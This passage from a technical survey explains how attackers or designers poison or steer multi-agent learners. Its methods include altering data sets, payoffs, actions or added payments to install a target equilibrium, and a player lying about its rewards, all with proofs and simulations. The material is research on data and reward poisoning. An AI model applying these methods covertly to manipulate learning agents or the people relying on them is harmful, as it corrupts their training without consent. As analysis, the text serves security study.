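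To see that the conditions are sufficient, suppose (x, y) is another equilibrium. Equilibria of zero-sum games are interchangeable, so (p, y) is an equilibrium too. Column then uses only best replies to p, and by the first condition these all lie in the support of q. Row must be indifferent among the actions in the support of p, so y solves the same equations as q and must equal q. The argument for x is the same.

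The conditions are also necessary. The strict inequalities follow from strict complementarity, as they did for pure targets. If the equations had a second solution, Column could move slightly from q towards it. All the probabilities would stay positive and Row's unused actions would still earn less than v, so the result would be a second equilibrium.

An invertible matrix is square, so both players must use the same number of actions. If Row mixes two actions and Column mixes three, Column's three probabilities and the value are four unknowns in only three equations, two for Row's indifference and one for the sum of the probabilities, so Column could shift its probabilities without disturbing the equilibrium. For a pure target, the matrix is always invertible, and only the strict inequalities remain as conditions.

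### Which probabilities and values are possible

Suppose payoffs must lie between −b and b, and the designer wants the game's value to fall in a chosen range. A value of 0 makes the game fair, while a casino would want a value slightly in the house's favour. Wu and colleagues prove that a suitable game exists if and only if the two supports have the same size and the range contains some number strictly between −b and b.

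The value cannot be an end point. If it were b, every payoff the players reach with positive probability would have to be b. With a pure target, Column would then have to lose more than b by deviating, which the limit forbids. With a mixed target, all payoffs in the supports would be equal, so the players could mix their actions there in any proportion.

For every other value, Wu and colleagues construct a game they call extended rock-paper-scissors. The k actions in each support are numbered from 1 to k. Row i has c/(pᵢqᵢ) in column i, −c/(pᵢqᵢ₊₁) in the next column, and 0 in the rest of the support. Column 1 counts as the column after column k. Against q, the two non-zero entries in row i contribute c/pᵢ and −c/pᵢ, so every row's expected payoff is 0. By the same cancellation, every column's expected payoff against p is also 0. With k = 3 and equal probabilities, each action wins against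 one opposing action, loses to another and ties with the third, which is rock-paper-scissors with the columns in a different order. For p = q = (2/3, 1/3) and c = 1/9, the construction produces the 2×2 game above.

The designer can easily add actions outside the support. Row's unused actions get a negative payoff against Column's support, and Column's unused actions give Row a positive payoff. To change the value, the designer shrinks all the payoffs and adds a constant. Halving the payoffs in the example game and adding 0.3 to each gives 0.425, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.8. The players still choose action 1 with probability 2/3, but Row now wins 0.3 on average.

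### Modifying a game cheaply

This construction shows that such a game exists, but it ignores the original payoffs, which the designer wants to change as little as possible. Because the target probabilities are fixed, the indifference equations and the condition on the value are linear in the payoffs. The strict inequalities and the invertibility condition are harder to handle.

Wu and colleagues handle these with a relax-and-perturb algorithm. They first replace the strict inequalities with a small margin ι, drop the invertibility condition, and solve the resulting convex program, which is linear if the cost is L1. They then add a small random multiple of the extended rock-paper-scissors game. Every action in a support earns 0 in that game against the target mix, so adding it changes neither the indifference conditions nor the value. The determinant of the coefficient matrix is a polynomial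 in the random multiple with at most k − 1 roots, so a random choice avoids all of them with probability 1. The multiple must be small enough not to use up the margin, and the program must leave that much room below the limit on payoffs.

An extreme case shows what the second step does. Suppose all the payoffs are 0 and the target is (2/3, 1/3) for both players. The players are already indifferent, so the convex program changes nothing, and every pair of strategies is an equilibrium. Adding 0.01 times the example game makes the target unique at a cost of 0.0225. Any smaller positive multiple would also work, so the designer can bring the cost as close to 0 as they like, but no modification has the lowest cost. This is why Wu and colleagues can guarantee only a near-optimal cost. The excess shrinks to zero along with the margin and the size of the perturbation.

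Small modifications of this kind leave the equilibrium very sensitive to errors in the payoffs players receive. Raising the payoff at (1, 1) in the slightly perturbed game from 0.0025 to 0.0125 would lower the equilibrium probability of action 1 from 0.667 to 0.462. The same increase of 0.01 moved it by only 0.003 in the original example. A designer who expects some error would need larger differences between the payoffs than the invertibility condition requires, and therefore a larger modification.

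Two-finger Morra, one of Wu and colleagues' examples, is a game where the value is the natural thing to correct. Each player shows one or two fingers. Row wins the total if it is even and pays the total if it is odd:

| | Column shows 1 | Column shows 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row shows 1 | 2 | −3 |
| Row shows 2 | −3 | 4 |

In equilibrium, both players show one finger with probability 7/12, and Row loses 1/12 per round on average. Adding 1/12 to every payoff makes the game fair, for a total change of 1/3. The linear program finds the smallest total change that makes the game fair while keeping the players' probabilities the same, which is 16/49, or about 0.327. It leaves the 4 alone, raises the 2 to 100/49 and raises both −3s to −20/7. If the players can show one finger with probability 4/7 instead, raising the 2 to 2.25 is enough, for a total change of 0.25.

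In a game with several steps, the conditions apply to each stage game. The target fixes the probabilities in every later state, so the value of a later state is a sum of its Q values with known weights, and all the constraints stay linear in the rewards. With 5 steps, 10 states and 10 actions for each of two players, there are 5,000 rewards to choose and 50 stage games. Each stage game has 20 conditions, one for each player's action, for a total of 1,000. Linear programs of this size are routine to solve. Over H steps, the designer can reach any total value strictly between −Hb and Hb.

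### Rewards from a fixed list

Some payoffs can only take certain values. Morra players can't pay each other 100/49 coins, and employee ratings, hourly wages in whole dollars, and wins, losses and draws also come in fixed steps. Han and colleagues therefore require every entry of the new game to come from a finite set Ω. This rules out unusual values, which also matters for detection. They return to pure targets and assume, like Wu and colleagues, that the players receive the new payoffs exactly.

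In a zero-sum game with any number of actions, a solution exists if and only if Ω has at least three values, because the target's payoff must be higher than the payoffs of Row's deviations and lower than those of Column's. In games that are not zero-sum, Han and colleagues make the target strictly dominant, which requires only two values, one for the target action and a lower one for every other action.

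A finite set also removes the need for a margin, because there is always a next value up and a next value down. Han and colleagues' algorithm for zero-sum games uses this to find the exact optimum. It tries each value ω in Ω as the payoff of the target. For each one, it sets the other payoffs as follows:

- A payoff for Row's deviation becomes the value in Ω nearest to the original, or the next value below ω if the nearest value is not below ω.
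- A payoff for Column's deviation becomes the nearest value, or the next value above ω if the nearest value is not above ω.
- Where both players deviate, the payoff becomes the nearest value, since no condition applies to it.

The algorithm then keeps the ω with the lowest total cost. Han and colleagues' example has Ω = {−1, 0, 1, 2} and these original payoffs:

| | Column plays 1 | Column plays 2 |
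|---|---|---|
| Row plays 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Row plays 2 | 0 | 0 |

Take (1, 1) as the target. Column already loses by switching to action 2, but Row is indifferent. The payoff at (2, 2) is in Ω and no condition applies to it, so it stays at 0. The other three payoffs depend on ω:

| Target's payoff ω | Payoff at (2, 1) | Payoff at (1, 2) | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | nothing in Ω is below −1 | 2 | impossible |
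| 0 | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | nothing in Ω is above 2 | impossible |

Two changes are optimal. The designer can lower Row's deviation payoff from 0 to −1 or raise the target's payoff from 0 to 1. With real-valued payoffs, a change of 0.01 would have been enough.

The restriction can also raise the cost of an attack considerably. In the rock-paper-scissors example from the section on zero-sum attacks, the poisoner made Rock the target at a cost of 2.02. If only −1, 0 and 1 are available, the target's payoff has to be 0, and the two tempting payoffs have to change from 1 to −1 and from −1 to 1. The cost is then 4, the same as for the simple attack that required no optimisation.

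Han and colleagues' designer can also choose the target. The designer assigns a value to each joint action, runs the algorithm for each one, and picks the joint action whose value exceeds its cost by the most. In the 2×2 example, the lowest costs are 1 for (1, 1), 3 for (1, 2), 2 for (2, 1) and 4 for (2, 2). A designer who values all four equally would choose (1, 1), but one who values (2, 1) at 1.5 more than the others would choose (2, 1).

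The fast version avoids recomputing the whole table for every ω, which would be slow if Ω were large. It starts with the largest ω and works down. Once a payoff for one of Row's deviations must be just below ω, it decreases with ω from then on. To update the cost at each step, the algorithm therefore only has to multiply the number of such payoffs by the size of the step. It handles Column's deviations the same way, with the signs reversed. The running time for one target is proportional to (|Ω| + |𝒜|) log|Ω|, where |𝒜| is again the number of joint actions.

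For general games, the problem splits into small independent problems, as it did for the dominant-strategy attack on data. The running time is exponential in the number of players, but so is the number of payoffs the algorithm has to read. The answer is the cheapest way to make the target strictly dominant, which may not be the cheapest way to make it the only equilibrium. Han and colleagues give this example:

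| | Column plays 1 | Column plays 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Row plays 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 2 |

Column always prefers action 1, and Row's only best reply to that is action 1, so (1, 1) is already the only Nash equilibrium. The algorithm would still change a payoff, because Row gets 0 from both actions when Column plays 2.

Han and colleagues tested the zero-sum algorithm on random games with six actions per player and ten allowed values. In every trial, a search through all the equilibria found only the target, and the cost matched that of an integer program to within 10⁻⁷. On larger games, the running time grew linearly with the number of joint actions. These runs check the proof and the implementation, using only randomly generated games.

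This exactness does not extend to games with several steps, for which Han and colleagues give only an integer program with a margin. Q values average over possible next states, so two Q values can differ by less than the smallest gap in Ω. For example, if an action leads with probability 0.1 to a state worth 1 more and otherwise makes no difference, its advantage is 0.1 even though all rewards are whole numbers. A margin as large as the smallest gap in Ω could rule out the optimal solution, so the designer has to try smaller and smaller margins.

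### Recommending the target

All of these methods, except promised payments at their lowest price, make the target the only equilibrium. McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimally Installing Strict Equilibria*, drop that requirement. Their designer publishes the game and a recommended behaviour, and the players check that each of them would do strictly worse by deviating alone. A rational player who expects the others to follow the recommendation will follow it too, even if the game has other equilibria. In the coordination game, a designer who wants (2, 2) need not change any payoffs, since (2, 2) is already a strict equilibrium.

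A mixed Nash equilibrium is never strict, so McMahan and colleagues use correlated and coarse correlated equilibria for random behaviour. Their main result is a complete description of the behaviours that a designer can make strict in one-shot games under these two notions. Random behaviour can be strict in the coordination game, for example. Suppose the designer flips a coin to decide whether to recommend (1, 1) or (2, 2). Each player expects 1.5 by following the recommendation, but only 1 by committing to action 1 and 0.5 by committing to action 2.

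This extra freedom is useful only when the players' interests partly coincide. In a two-player zero-sum game, every action that a player uses in a coarse correlated equilibrium earns the value of the game against the overall frequencies of the other player's actions. The player therefore loses nothing by committing to one of these actions, so an equilibrium with random behaviour is never strict.

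McMahan and colleagues also work out the largest possible margin of strictness for a given limit on rewards. They give nearly linear-time algorithms that decide whether a behaviour is installable and produce a simple game for it. For designers who want to minimise a cost, they give linear programs of polynomial size. For games with several steps, their conditions are sufficient but not a complete description.

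The cost can be the total change to all rewards, as in data poisoning, or a total that weights each change by how often the players reach it when they follow the target. Under the weighted cost, changes to the rewards for joint actions that the players never choose add nothing to the cost, just as Monderer and Tennenholtz's outsider pays nothing for promises that never fall due. If there was no earlier game to stay close to, the designer can instead maximise the players' total payoff or the payoff of the worst-off player.

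Data poisoners can use little of this, because an attacker working in secret cannot announce which equilibrium it wants, and learners who compute an equilibrium from a data set have no recommendation to coordinate on.

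## Poisoning agents while they learn

When an attacker alters payoffs during play rather than editing a data set, only changes to payoffs that the agents receive count toward the size of the attack. If the changes teach the agents to keep to the target, and the target's own payoff is left unchanged, the attacker soon has few changes left to make. Over T rounds, the attacker therefore wants the agents to choose the target in all but a share of rounds that shrinks to zero as T grows, while the total change to the payoffs they receive grows more slowly than T.

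### Game redesign

*Game Redesign in No-regret Game Playing* (Ma, Wu and Zhu, 2021) shows how to do this when agents play the same one-shot game repeatedly. Wu's dissertation covers the same attack. The players don't know the payoffs at the start, and after each round each player sees only its own payoff, not the others' actions or payoffs. The designer, who may be benevolent or malicious, knows the original game and how fast the players' regret grows. Before each round, the designer sets a payoff for every joint action, and these payoffs replace the original ones.

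The basic method, interior design, uses the same altered game in every round. It keeps the payoffs of the target joint action π† and rewrites the others. Let M be the number of players and d(a) the number of them who follow the target in joint action a. Suppose payoffs must stay between L and U, and every player's target payoff is at least ρ away from both limits. The new payoffs are

R′ᵢ(a) = Rᵢ(π†) + (1 − d(a)/M)·ρ if player i follows the target, and

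R′ᵢ(a) = Rᵢ(π†) − (d(a)/M)·ρ if player i deviates.

(The paper uses losses rather than payoffs, so its signs are reversed.) The formula subtracts dρ/M from each deviator's payoff and splits the total equally among the players who follow the target. These changes sum to zero, so if the target's payoffs also sum to zero, the whole new game is zero-sum.

To find the dominance gap, suppose k of the other players follow the target. If player i follows it too, d is k + 1, and i gets Rᵢ(π†) + (1 − (k+1)/M)ρ. If i deviates, d is k, and i gets Rᵢ(π†) − (k/M)ρ. The difference is

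(1 − (k+1)/M + k/M)·ρ = (1 − 1/M)·ρ,

whatever k is. The target action is therefore strictly dominant for every player, by the same amount in every case. The formula doesn't use all the available room. No fine or bonus exceeds (1 − 1/M)ρ, so the designer could multiply them all by M/(M − 1) and widen the gap to ρ without leaving the permitted range.

A player's regret is how much worse it did than the best fixed action in hindsight. In the redesigned game, that action is the target, and a player loses exactly (1 − 1/M)ρ each time it deviates. Its number of deviations is therefore its regret divided by this gap. With M = 2 and ρ = 1, the gap is 0.5, so a regret of at most 1,000 after 100,000 rounds allows at most 2,000 deviations per player. Even if the two players never deviate in the same round, both choose the target in at least 96,000 rounds. If regret grows with the square root of the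 number of rounds, it reaches 10,000 after ten million rounds, and at least one player deviates in at most 0.4% of them.

The cost is zero in any round where everyone follows the target, because the designer leaves that payoff unchanged. In any other round it is bounded, so the total cost grows no faster than the regret. The offline attack on many players also made the target dominant, but its cost grew exponentially with the number of players. Here the designer still has to prepare exponentially many payoffs, but the L1 cost counts only the cells that players visit. They rarely visit the altered ones, so the bound on this cost grows only with M². If the cost counted every altered cell in every round, visited or not, the total would grow in proportion to T.

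The prisoner's dilemma shows the method at work. A malicious designer, for example a mafia boss, wants both prisoners to stay silent. These are one prisoner's payoffs before and after the redesign:

| | Other stays silent | Other confesses |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner stays silent | −2, unchanged | −5, becomes −1.5 |
| Prisoner confesses | −1, becomes −2.5 | −4, unchanged |

Silence has now replaced confessing as the dominant action. The plain formula would have changed the −4 to −2, but Ma and colleagues let the designer keep any original payoff that already favours the target by more than the formula requires. This reduces the total change to the payoffs, although it can make a zero-sum game no longer zero-sum. When one prisoner confesses and the other doesn't, the two payoff changes add up to 5. If that happened in 4,000 of 100,000 rounds, the changes would total 20,000, or 0.2 per round.

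The regret of 1,000 in this calculation is only an illustration. The proven bound for EXP3.P in this game is about 9,800 after 100,000 rounds, which would allow the prisoners to miss the target in 39% of those rounds. After 10,000 rounds, the bound guarantees nothing because it allows more misses than there are rounds.

### Targets at the edge of the payoff range

Interior design requires the target's payoffs to lie strictly between the lowest and highest allowed payoffs. Suppose the designer wants Row to play Rock and Column to play Paper in rock-paper-scissors. Row then gets −1, the lowest allowed payoff, so the designer can't punish Row for switching by giving it a lower one.

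The boundary design gets around this by changing the target's payoff too, but less and less as time goes on. The designer first builds a source game by applying the interior formula to invented target payoffs, for example 0 for both players. In a second game, the destination, every joint action pays what the target originally paid. In round t, the players face the mixture

wₜ × source game + (1 − wₜ) × destination game, with wₜ = t^(α+κ−1).

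Here α is the exponent of regret growth (1/2 for EXP3.P), and the designer chooses a positive κ below 1 − α.

The gap in round t is (1 − 1/M)ρwₜ. It shrinks towards zero, but the sum of the gaps over T rounds grows like T^(α+κ), faster than the regret, so the players can't keep deviating. When they choose the target, the designer incurs a cost proportional to wₜ, because the target's payoff still differs from its original value by that much. A larger κ makes the players conform sooner but raises this cost. For EXP3.P, κ = 1/4 gives the best bound on cost, and both the cost and the number of rounds in which the players don't choose the target then grow no faster than T^(3/4).

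With κ = 0.3, Row gets 0 for playing Rock against Paper in the first round, −0.75 in round 1,000 and −0.96 in round ten million. By then, Row's other two actions are only 0.02 worse. Row loses almost every game and has correctly learned that no other action does better under these payoffs.

A game that people win, lose or tie has no payoff of −0.75, so the discrete design draws a win or a loss at random with the right average. In round 1,000, Row loses with probability 87.5% and wins with probability 12.5%. The designer in the previous section could not randomise like this, because they had to choose one permanent table of discrete payoffs. Ma and colleagues suggest that the discrete version is harder to detect. That seems right for players who see only their own results, but anyone who also saw the moves would notice that Rock sometimes beats Paper.

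### Four simulated games

Ma and colleagues simulated EXP3.P learners in four games and averaged five trials for each setting. In the volunteer's dilemma, three players each lose 10 if nobody volunteers. If somebody does, each player who didn't volunteer gains 1. The designer wants all three to volunteer. In the tragedy of the commons, two farmers each graze up to 15 sheep, and the price of a sheep is √(30 − n), where n is the total number of sheep. At equilibrium, each farmer grazes 12 sheep and earns about 29.4. The designer wants each to graze 10, which earns each farmer about 31.6. The table gives the share of rounds in which all players chose the target, followed by the average cost per round. Both rock-paper-scissors designs use κ = 0.3.

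| Game | 10,000 rounds | 100,000 rounds | 1 million rounds | 10 million rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer's dilemma | 60%, 0.98 | 82%, 0.44 | 94%, 0.15 | 98%, 0.05 |
| Tragedy of the commons | 41%, 9.4 | 77%, 4.2 | 92%, 1.4 | 98%, 0.5 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 85%, 0.71 | 94%, 0.28 | 98%, 0.09 | 99%, 0.03 |
| Rock-paper-scissors, boundary | 34%, 1.7 | 60%, 1.2 | 76%, 0.73 | 88%, 0.40 |
| Rock-paper-scissors, discrete | 35%, 1.7 | 59%, 1.2 | 75%, 0.79 | 88%, 0.41 |

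The growth rates match the theory. Between 100,000 and ten million rounds, the total cost in the volunteer's dilemma rose from about 44,000 to about 500,000, a factor of 11, compared with 10 for square-root growth. In rock-paper-scissors, the cost of the boundary design rose by a factor of 33. The κ with the lowest cost in these runs was between 0.3 and 0.4 rather than 1/4, but it moved towards 1/4 when the simulations ran for 100 million rounds.

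The attack was also slow in the simulations, even in games with two or three actions per player. The designer needed more than 100,000 rounds to get players to the target 95% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma, and more than a million in the volunteer's dilemma. In rock-paper-scissors, the designer had still not reached that level after ten million rounds. Whether the "vanishing" cost is small in practice therefore depends on how long the agents keep playing.

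### Why approximate equilibria matter

Liu and Lai extend the problem to Markov games, with an attacker that can change actions as well as rewards. The attacker's loss is the number of times an agent departs from the target policy or, if the attacker is maximising a private reward, how far that reward falls short of the best possible. The two goals are equivalent for a white-box attacker, because it can compute the policy that maximises its private reward in advance and make it the target.

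Making the target the only equilibrium is not enough, because learning algorithms find equilibria only approximately. Suppose the target action is dominant by 0.01, and the algorithms guarantee only that no agent can gain more than 0.05 by deviating. The agents could then settle on a joint action that avoids the target in every round, and the attacker's loss would grow in proportion to T. The attacker must therefore also rule out approximate coarse correlated equilibria that avoid the target. This means that whenever play avoids the target, some agent must be able to gain more than the algorithms' tolerance by deviating.

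The same condition applies to no-regret learners, because their average play is an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium with a tolerance equal to their average regret. For example, a regret of 1,000 over 100,000 rounds gives a tolerance of 0.01. If the dominance gap were 0.01 or less, the players could miss the target in every round without exceeding their regret bound.

Correlated behaviour needs a stricter limit on the tolerance than the one Liu and Lai give, which is the dominance gap. If two agents take turns deviating, one in each round, they never choose the target together, yet each would gain only half the gap by committing to it. With m agents taking turns, the tolerance has to be below the gap divided by m. For learners that become more accurate over time, the stricter limit affects only how long the attack takes.

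### When changing only actions or only rewards fails

A cheap attack has to leave the agents alone when they follow the target. Liu and Lai construct two games in which this leaves an attacker with too little power, even one who knows the whole game. In a one-step game, both agents receive the same reward:

| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 cooperates | 1 | 0.5 |
| Agent 1 defects | 0.5 | 0.1 |

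The attacker wants both agents to defect but can change only their actions. The agents get at least 0.1 whatever actions it substitutes, so it can't make any alternative worse than the target. To make defecting clearly better, it has to override the agents' actions even when both defect. For example, to raise their average reward for defecting from 0.1 to 0.2, it must send "cooperate, cooperate" to the environment in one of every nine rounds in which both defect, forever.

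The result covers only attackers whose rule stays the same over time. In this game, a fading attack modeled on the boundary design would work. When both agents defect in round t, the attacker makes both cooperate with probability t^(−1/4). When only one defects, the attacker makes both cooperate with half that probability. In all other cases, it makes both defect. Each agent then gains 0.45·t^(−1/4) by defecting, whatever the other does. If regret grows with the square root of T, the cost and the number of missed rounds grow no faster than T^(3/4).

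The counterexample for reward poisoning has two steps. If both agents defect in the starting state, they move to state 2 with probability 0.9 and to state 3 with probability 0.1. After any other joint action, they move to state 2 with probability 0.1 and to state 3 with probability 0.9. The attacker wants both agents to defect in every state. When both defect, each receives a reward of 0.2 in the starting state, 0.1 in state 2 and 0.9 in state 3, so the target policy gives each agent an expected total reward of 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.38. Even if the attacker cuts the immediate reward for deviating to 0, the lowest reward allowed, an agent who deviates at the start and defects afterwards has an expected total reward of 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82.

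The attacker has to close this gap of 0.44 by changing rewards that the agents also receive under the target policy. The way that alters rewards least on average is to cut the reward for defecting in state 3 from 0.9 to 0.35. The target policy reaches that state in a tenth of episodes, so the cut lowers each agent's reward by an average of 0.055 per episode, and this amount does not shrink over time. If rewards had no lower limit, the attacker could close the gap by punishing the first deviation harshly, but Liu and Lai note that rewards outside the usual range are easy to detect.

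They also give conditions under which each kind of attack works on its own. For action poisoning, every state and step must have some joint action that is worse than the target for every agent. When anyone deviates, the attacker sends the environment either the target action or this bad one. It sends the bad one with probability 1/(2m) if one of the m agents deviates, and the probability rises by the same amount with each further deviator, so every agent has a reason to return to the target. With two agents, the probability is 25% if one deviates and 50% if both do. The bound on the attacker's total manipulation also assumes that the damage the bad action does at each step is at least as large as the most it could do in all later steps together.

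For reward poisoning, the target's rewards must be high enough to leave room for a punishment. Let Δ be the difference between the highest and lowest mean rewards anywhere in the game. With H − h steps left after the current one, an agent that deviates could gain at most (H − h)Δ from later rewards. The attacker therefore gives that agent the target's reward minus both (H − h)Δ and a further margin η. Since rewards must stay between 0 and 1, the target's reward must be at least η + (H − h)Δ. In a ten-step game, this requires all mean rewards to lie within a range narrower than 1/9. Liu and Lai concede that both conditions may be too strict in practice.

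### Changing both

The mixed attack works without either condition and needs hardly any information. If an agent chooses its target action, the attacker does nothing. If the agent chooses any other action, the attacker replaces that action with the target action and sets the agent's reward to 0.

The environment then always receives the target joint action, so no agent can influence which state comes next. An agent who follows the target gets the reward for it even when others deviate, and an agent who deviates gets zero. Each deviation therefore lowers the agent's mean reward by at least R_min, the lowest mean reward any agent gets under the target policy in any state or step. The method requires R_min to be positive, so the target's mean rewards must again be above the bottom of the range. In the two-step game above, R_min is 0.1.

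The agents' regret guarantee still applies under this attack because the attacker's rule depends only on the current step, state and actions. The agents are in effect learning another Markov game, in which the target policy is dominant. With m agents, the loss, which counts departures from the target, is at most m times each agent's regret divided by R_min. The attack cost is at most twice the loss, because each departure involves one replaced action and a reward change of at most 1. For two agents with a regret of 1,000 each and R_min = 0.1, the loss is at most 20,000 and the attack cost at most 40,000. These figures assume learners that have not been hardened against corrupted feedback.

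A grey-box attacker can use the mixed attack from the start, but a black-box attacker must first find a target policy. During an exploration phase, it overrides every action to try out the game and always gives each agent a reward of 1, so that the agents learn no preferences. The attacker keeps upper and lower estimates of what each policy would earn it, picks a policy whose two estimates are close, and then starts the mixed attack.

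Liu and Lai analyse this attack on V-learning, an algorithm in which each agent learns separately, without a central controller. If the attacker explores for K^(2/3) of the K episodes, both the attack loss and the attack cost grow no faster than K^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors. With ten million episodes, the attacker would explore for about 46,000. Exploring for less time would lower the attack cost but leave the attacker with a worse target.

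The constants in this bound are very large. One simulation runs for ten million episodes of six steps each, with three recycling robots, eight states and two actions per robot. The attacker can lose at most 60 million in that time, but a single term of the bound exceeds 20 billion. The theorem therefore describes how the loss grows over much longer runs, and only the simulations show what happens in runs of this length.

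Liu and Lai plot those results as curves. In the two-step counterexample, the cost and loss of the mixed attack grew more and more slowly, while those of the action-only and reward-only attacks grew in proportion to time. When the target was instead to cooperate in the first two states and defect in the third, all three attacks worked. In the robot game, the attacker tried to maximise the first robot's rewards or minimise the other two's, and the black-box attack did almost as well as the grey-box one. All of these learners keep separate estimates for each of a handful of states.

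### Steering by payments

Economists and computer scientists have studied a friendlier version of the problem, in which an outsider may add rewards but never take any away. Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2023), in *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, call it the steering problem. The stag hunt is the standard example:

| | Column hunts | Column gathers |
|---|---|---|
| Row hunts | 5, 5 | 0, 4 |
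| Row gathers | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both (hunt, hunt) and (gather, gather) are equilibria, but learners often end up in (gather, gather), the worse one, because hunting alone pays nothing. Suppose an outsider applies Monderer and Tennenholtz's idea to these learners and promises 3 to anyone who hunts alone. Hunting then pays 1 more than gathering, whatever the other player does. As in game redesign, the players' regret limits the number of rounds in which they gather, and the outsider pays nothing once both hunt.

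As with those promises, an outsider who can only add rewards has to keep adding them in every round if the target is not already an equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma above, that means adding at least 1 per prisoner each round. The designer avoided this by making confession worse, which does not change the rewards the prisoners receive once nobody confesses. To avoid having to add rewards indefinitely, Zhang and colleagues restrict their targets to equilibria of the original game.

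Some of those equilibria involve ties, so the outsider also pays a small bonus for each target action to make that action strictly better. The players collect this bonus in every target round, so it has to shrink as T grows. If regret grows with the square root of T, the average payment and the distance from the target both fall like T^(−1/4). The boundary design has the same rate per round because it also has to pay for a shrinking gap in rounds where everyone follows the target.

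No fixed total budget B is enough to steer the players, even though the average payment per round can shrink to zero. Zhang and colleagues prove this with a coordination game in which the players keep returning to the wrong equilibrium. To make that equilibrium unstable in a given round, the outsider has to offer payments of more than 1/2, and the players can respond by choosing actions that collect them. The outsider can afford this at most 2B times. After that, the players stay at the wrong equilibrium without violating their regret bound.

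Steering becomes harder when players move in turn and the outsider sees only the moves they actually make. In one of the paper's examples, an n-player version of the stag hunt, everyone is gathering. The outsider can reward a lone hunter without also paying the hunters in the good equilibrium in only one situation. That situation comes up once in n(n + 1) rounds, so the payment there has to grow with n. As a result, no fixed cap on single payments works for all such games. If the cap can grow like T^(1/8), steering is possible again, but the average payment falls only like T^(−1/8).

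Steering players to a mixed equilibrium requires advice as well as payments. The outsider privately recommends an action to each player and rewards them for following it. A secret attacker can't give this advice. Without it, an outsider whose average payment shrinks to zero can't steer players to certain mixed equilibria.

Huang, Thoma and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty*, do not assume that the agents are no-regret learners. Their agents update their policies using only the current policies and rewards. The outsider may again only add rewards, up to a cap, but the target need not be an equilibrium. The goal is for the agents to be at the target after a fixed number of updates, and nothing in the method keeps them there once the added rewards stop.

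| Work | What the outsider may change | Possible targets | Does the cost per round vanish? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | payoffs, up or down within a range | any joint action | yes |
| Liu and Lai, mixed attack | rewards and actions | any deterministic policy with positive rewards | yes |
| Zhang and colleagues | added payments, and advice for mixed targets | equilibria of the original game | yes, but the total must grow |
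| Huang and colleagues | added rewards up to a cap | not only equilibria | no guarantee |

Huang and colleagues have the outsider weigh the cost against how close the agents end up to the target. They prove that for a common family of learning rules, a steering strategy can bring the agents as close to the target as desired from any starting policy that gives every action some probability, if the cap and the number of updates are large enough.

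Their outsider also doesn't know exactly how the agents learn. It has a list of candidate learning rules, practises on simulations of them, and gets only one run with the real agents. In the stag hunt, they tested two average learning rates, 0.7 and 1.0. A strategy trained for the faster agents reached the required accuracy in only 13% of runs with the slower ones. A strategy trained for the slower agents always worked on the faster ones, but cost 8.2 instead of 5.6. When the outsider updated its beliefs about the learning rate during the run, it succeeded in 87% of runs with slow agents and 99% with fast ones, at costs of 10.5 and 6.1. Offline attackers face the same asymmetry when they misjudge the learners' uncertainty.

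### Neural-network learners

The regret bounds behind these attacks apply to algorithms such as EXP3.P and V-learning. A neural network trained by a standard policy-gradient method has no such bound, so researchers have to run experiments to find out how often it will depart from a target.

Huang and colleagues ran a stag hunt with two agents on a 3×3 grid, with a stag in one corner and hares in the opposite one. Each agent sees the grid as a small image and chooses its moves with a convolutional neural network that has thousands of parameters. Both agents learn by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient method. If they reach the stag together, each gets 0.25. If they reach the hares together, each gets 0.1. If only one reaches the hares, it gets 0.2 and the other gets nothing. An episode lasts 16 moves, enough to catch the stag eight times, for a combined reward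 of 4.

Before each adjustment, the outsider watches 256 episodes of play, but it does not see the agents' networks. Its own network then sets eight extra rewards, four per agent, for catching the stag or the hares, together or alone. The agents learned to chase the stag with these rewards and to go for the hares without them. The published curves show the average over five steering strategies, each trained from a different random seed.

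The result suggests that an outsider can move neural-network learners from one equilibrium to another by changing a few rewards, without access to their parameters. This is an easy test for an attacker, because both agents are better off catching the stag, and catching it together is already stable once they have learned to do it. A poisoner may want a joint policy that harms the agents and that they would abandon if they saw their true rewards. The outsider also didn't have to make its payments shrink toward zero over time, so the experiment doesn't show whether the low long-run payments in the theorems carry over to networks.

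## When the attacker is one of the players

The attackers described so far were outside the game and needed some way to alter records, payoffs or actions. A player doesn't need that access, because the other players have to plan around what it does. It can mislead them about its preferences, or change how it plays while they are training. Neither method alters the victim's rewards, which limits what the attacker can achieve. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, neither can get the other prisoner to stay silent, because confessing is better for that prisoner whatever the attacker does.

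### Lying about one's own rewards

In *Inception*, McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2024) study a player who lies about its rewards. They give the example of a first-price auction, in which a bidder may misstate its intended bid so that the others bid less.

The model has two players, an attacker who knows both players' rewards and a victim who knows its own rewards and the transition probabilities but has only a claim about the attacker's rewards. The victim uses this claim to form a belief set, the set of policies it thinks the attacker might follow. The set could be a single policy, every possible policy, or the attacker's part of every equilibrium of the claimed game. The victim then picks the policy that does best in the worst case over this set. The attacker knows how the victim forms its beliefs, so it can predict this choice. The model has no penalty for lying. The paper has no experiments.

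Here is the paper's example, with the victim's payoff first:

| | Attacker plays L | Attacker plays R |
|---|---|---|
| Victim plays U | 0, 5 | 1, 0 |
| Victim plays D | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |

The attacker gets a positive payoff only at (U, L). If the victim knows this, it expects L and plays D, and the attacker gets 0. But suppose the attacker claims that R gives it 5 + ε against U and ε against D. Under these claimed payoffs, R is better than L by ε whatever the victim does, so the victim expects R and plays U. The attacker then plays L and gets 5, while the victim gets 0 instead of the 1 it expected.

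The true game has other equilibria besides (D, L), which McMahan and colleagues call the only one. When the victim plays D, the attacker is indifferent between L and R, so it could also play R up to half the time. It gets 0 in all of these equilibria, so the attacker still gains 5 by lying.

The attacker could not do as well by honestly committing to a strategy. To make U the victim's better choice, it would have to play R more than half the time, and it would then earn slightly less than 2.5 on average.

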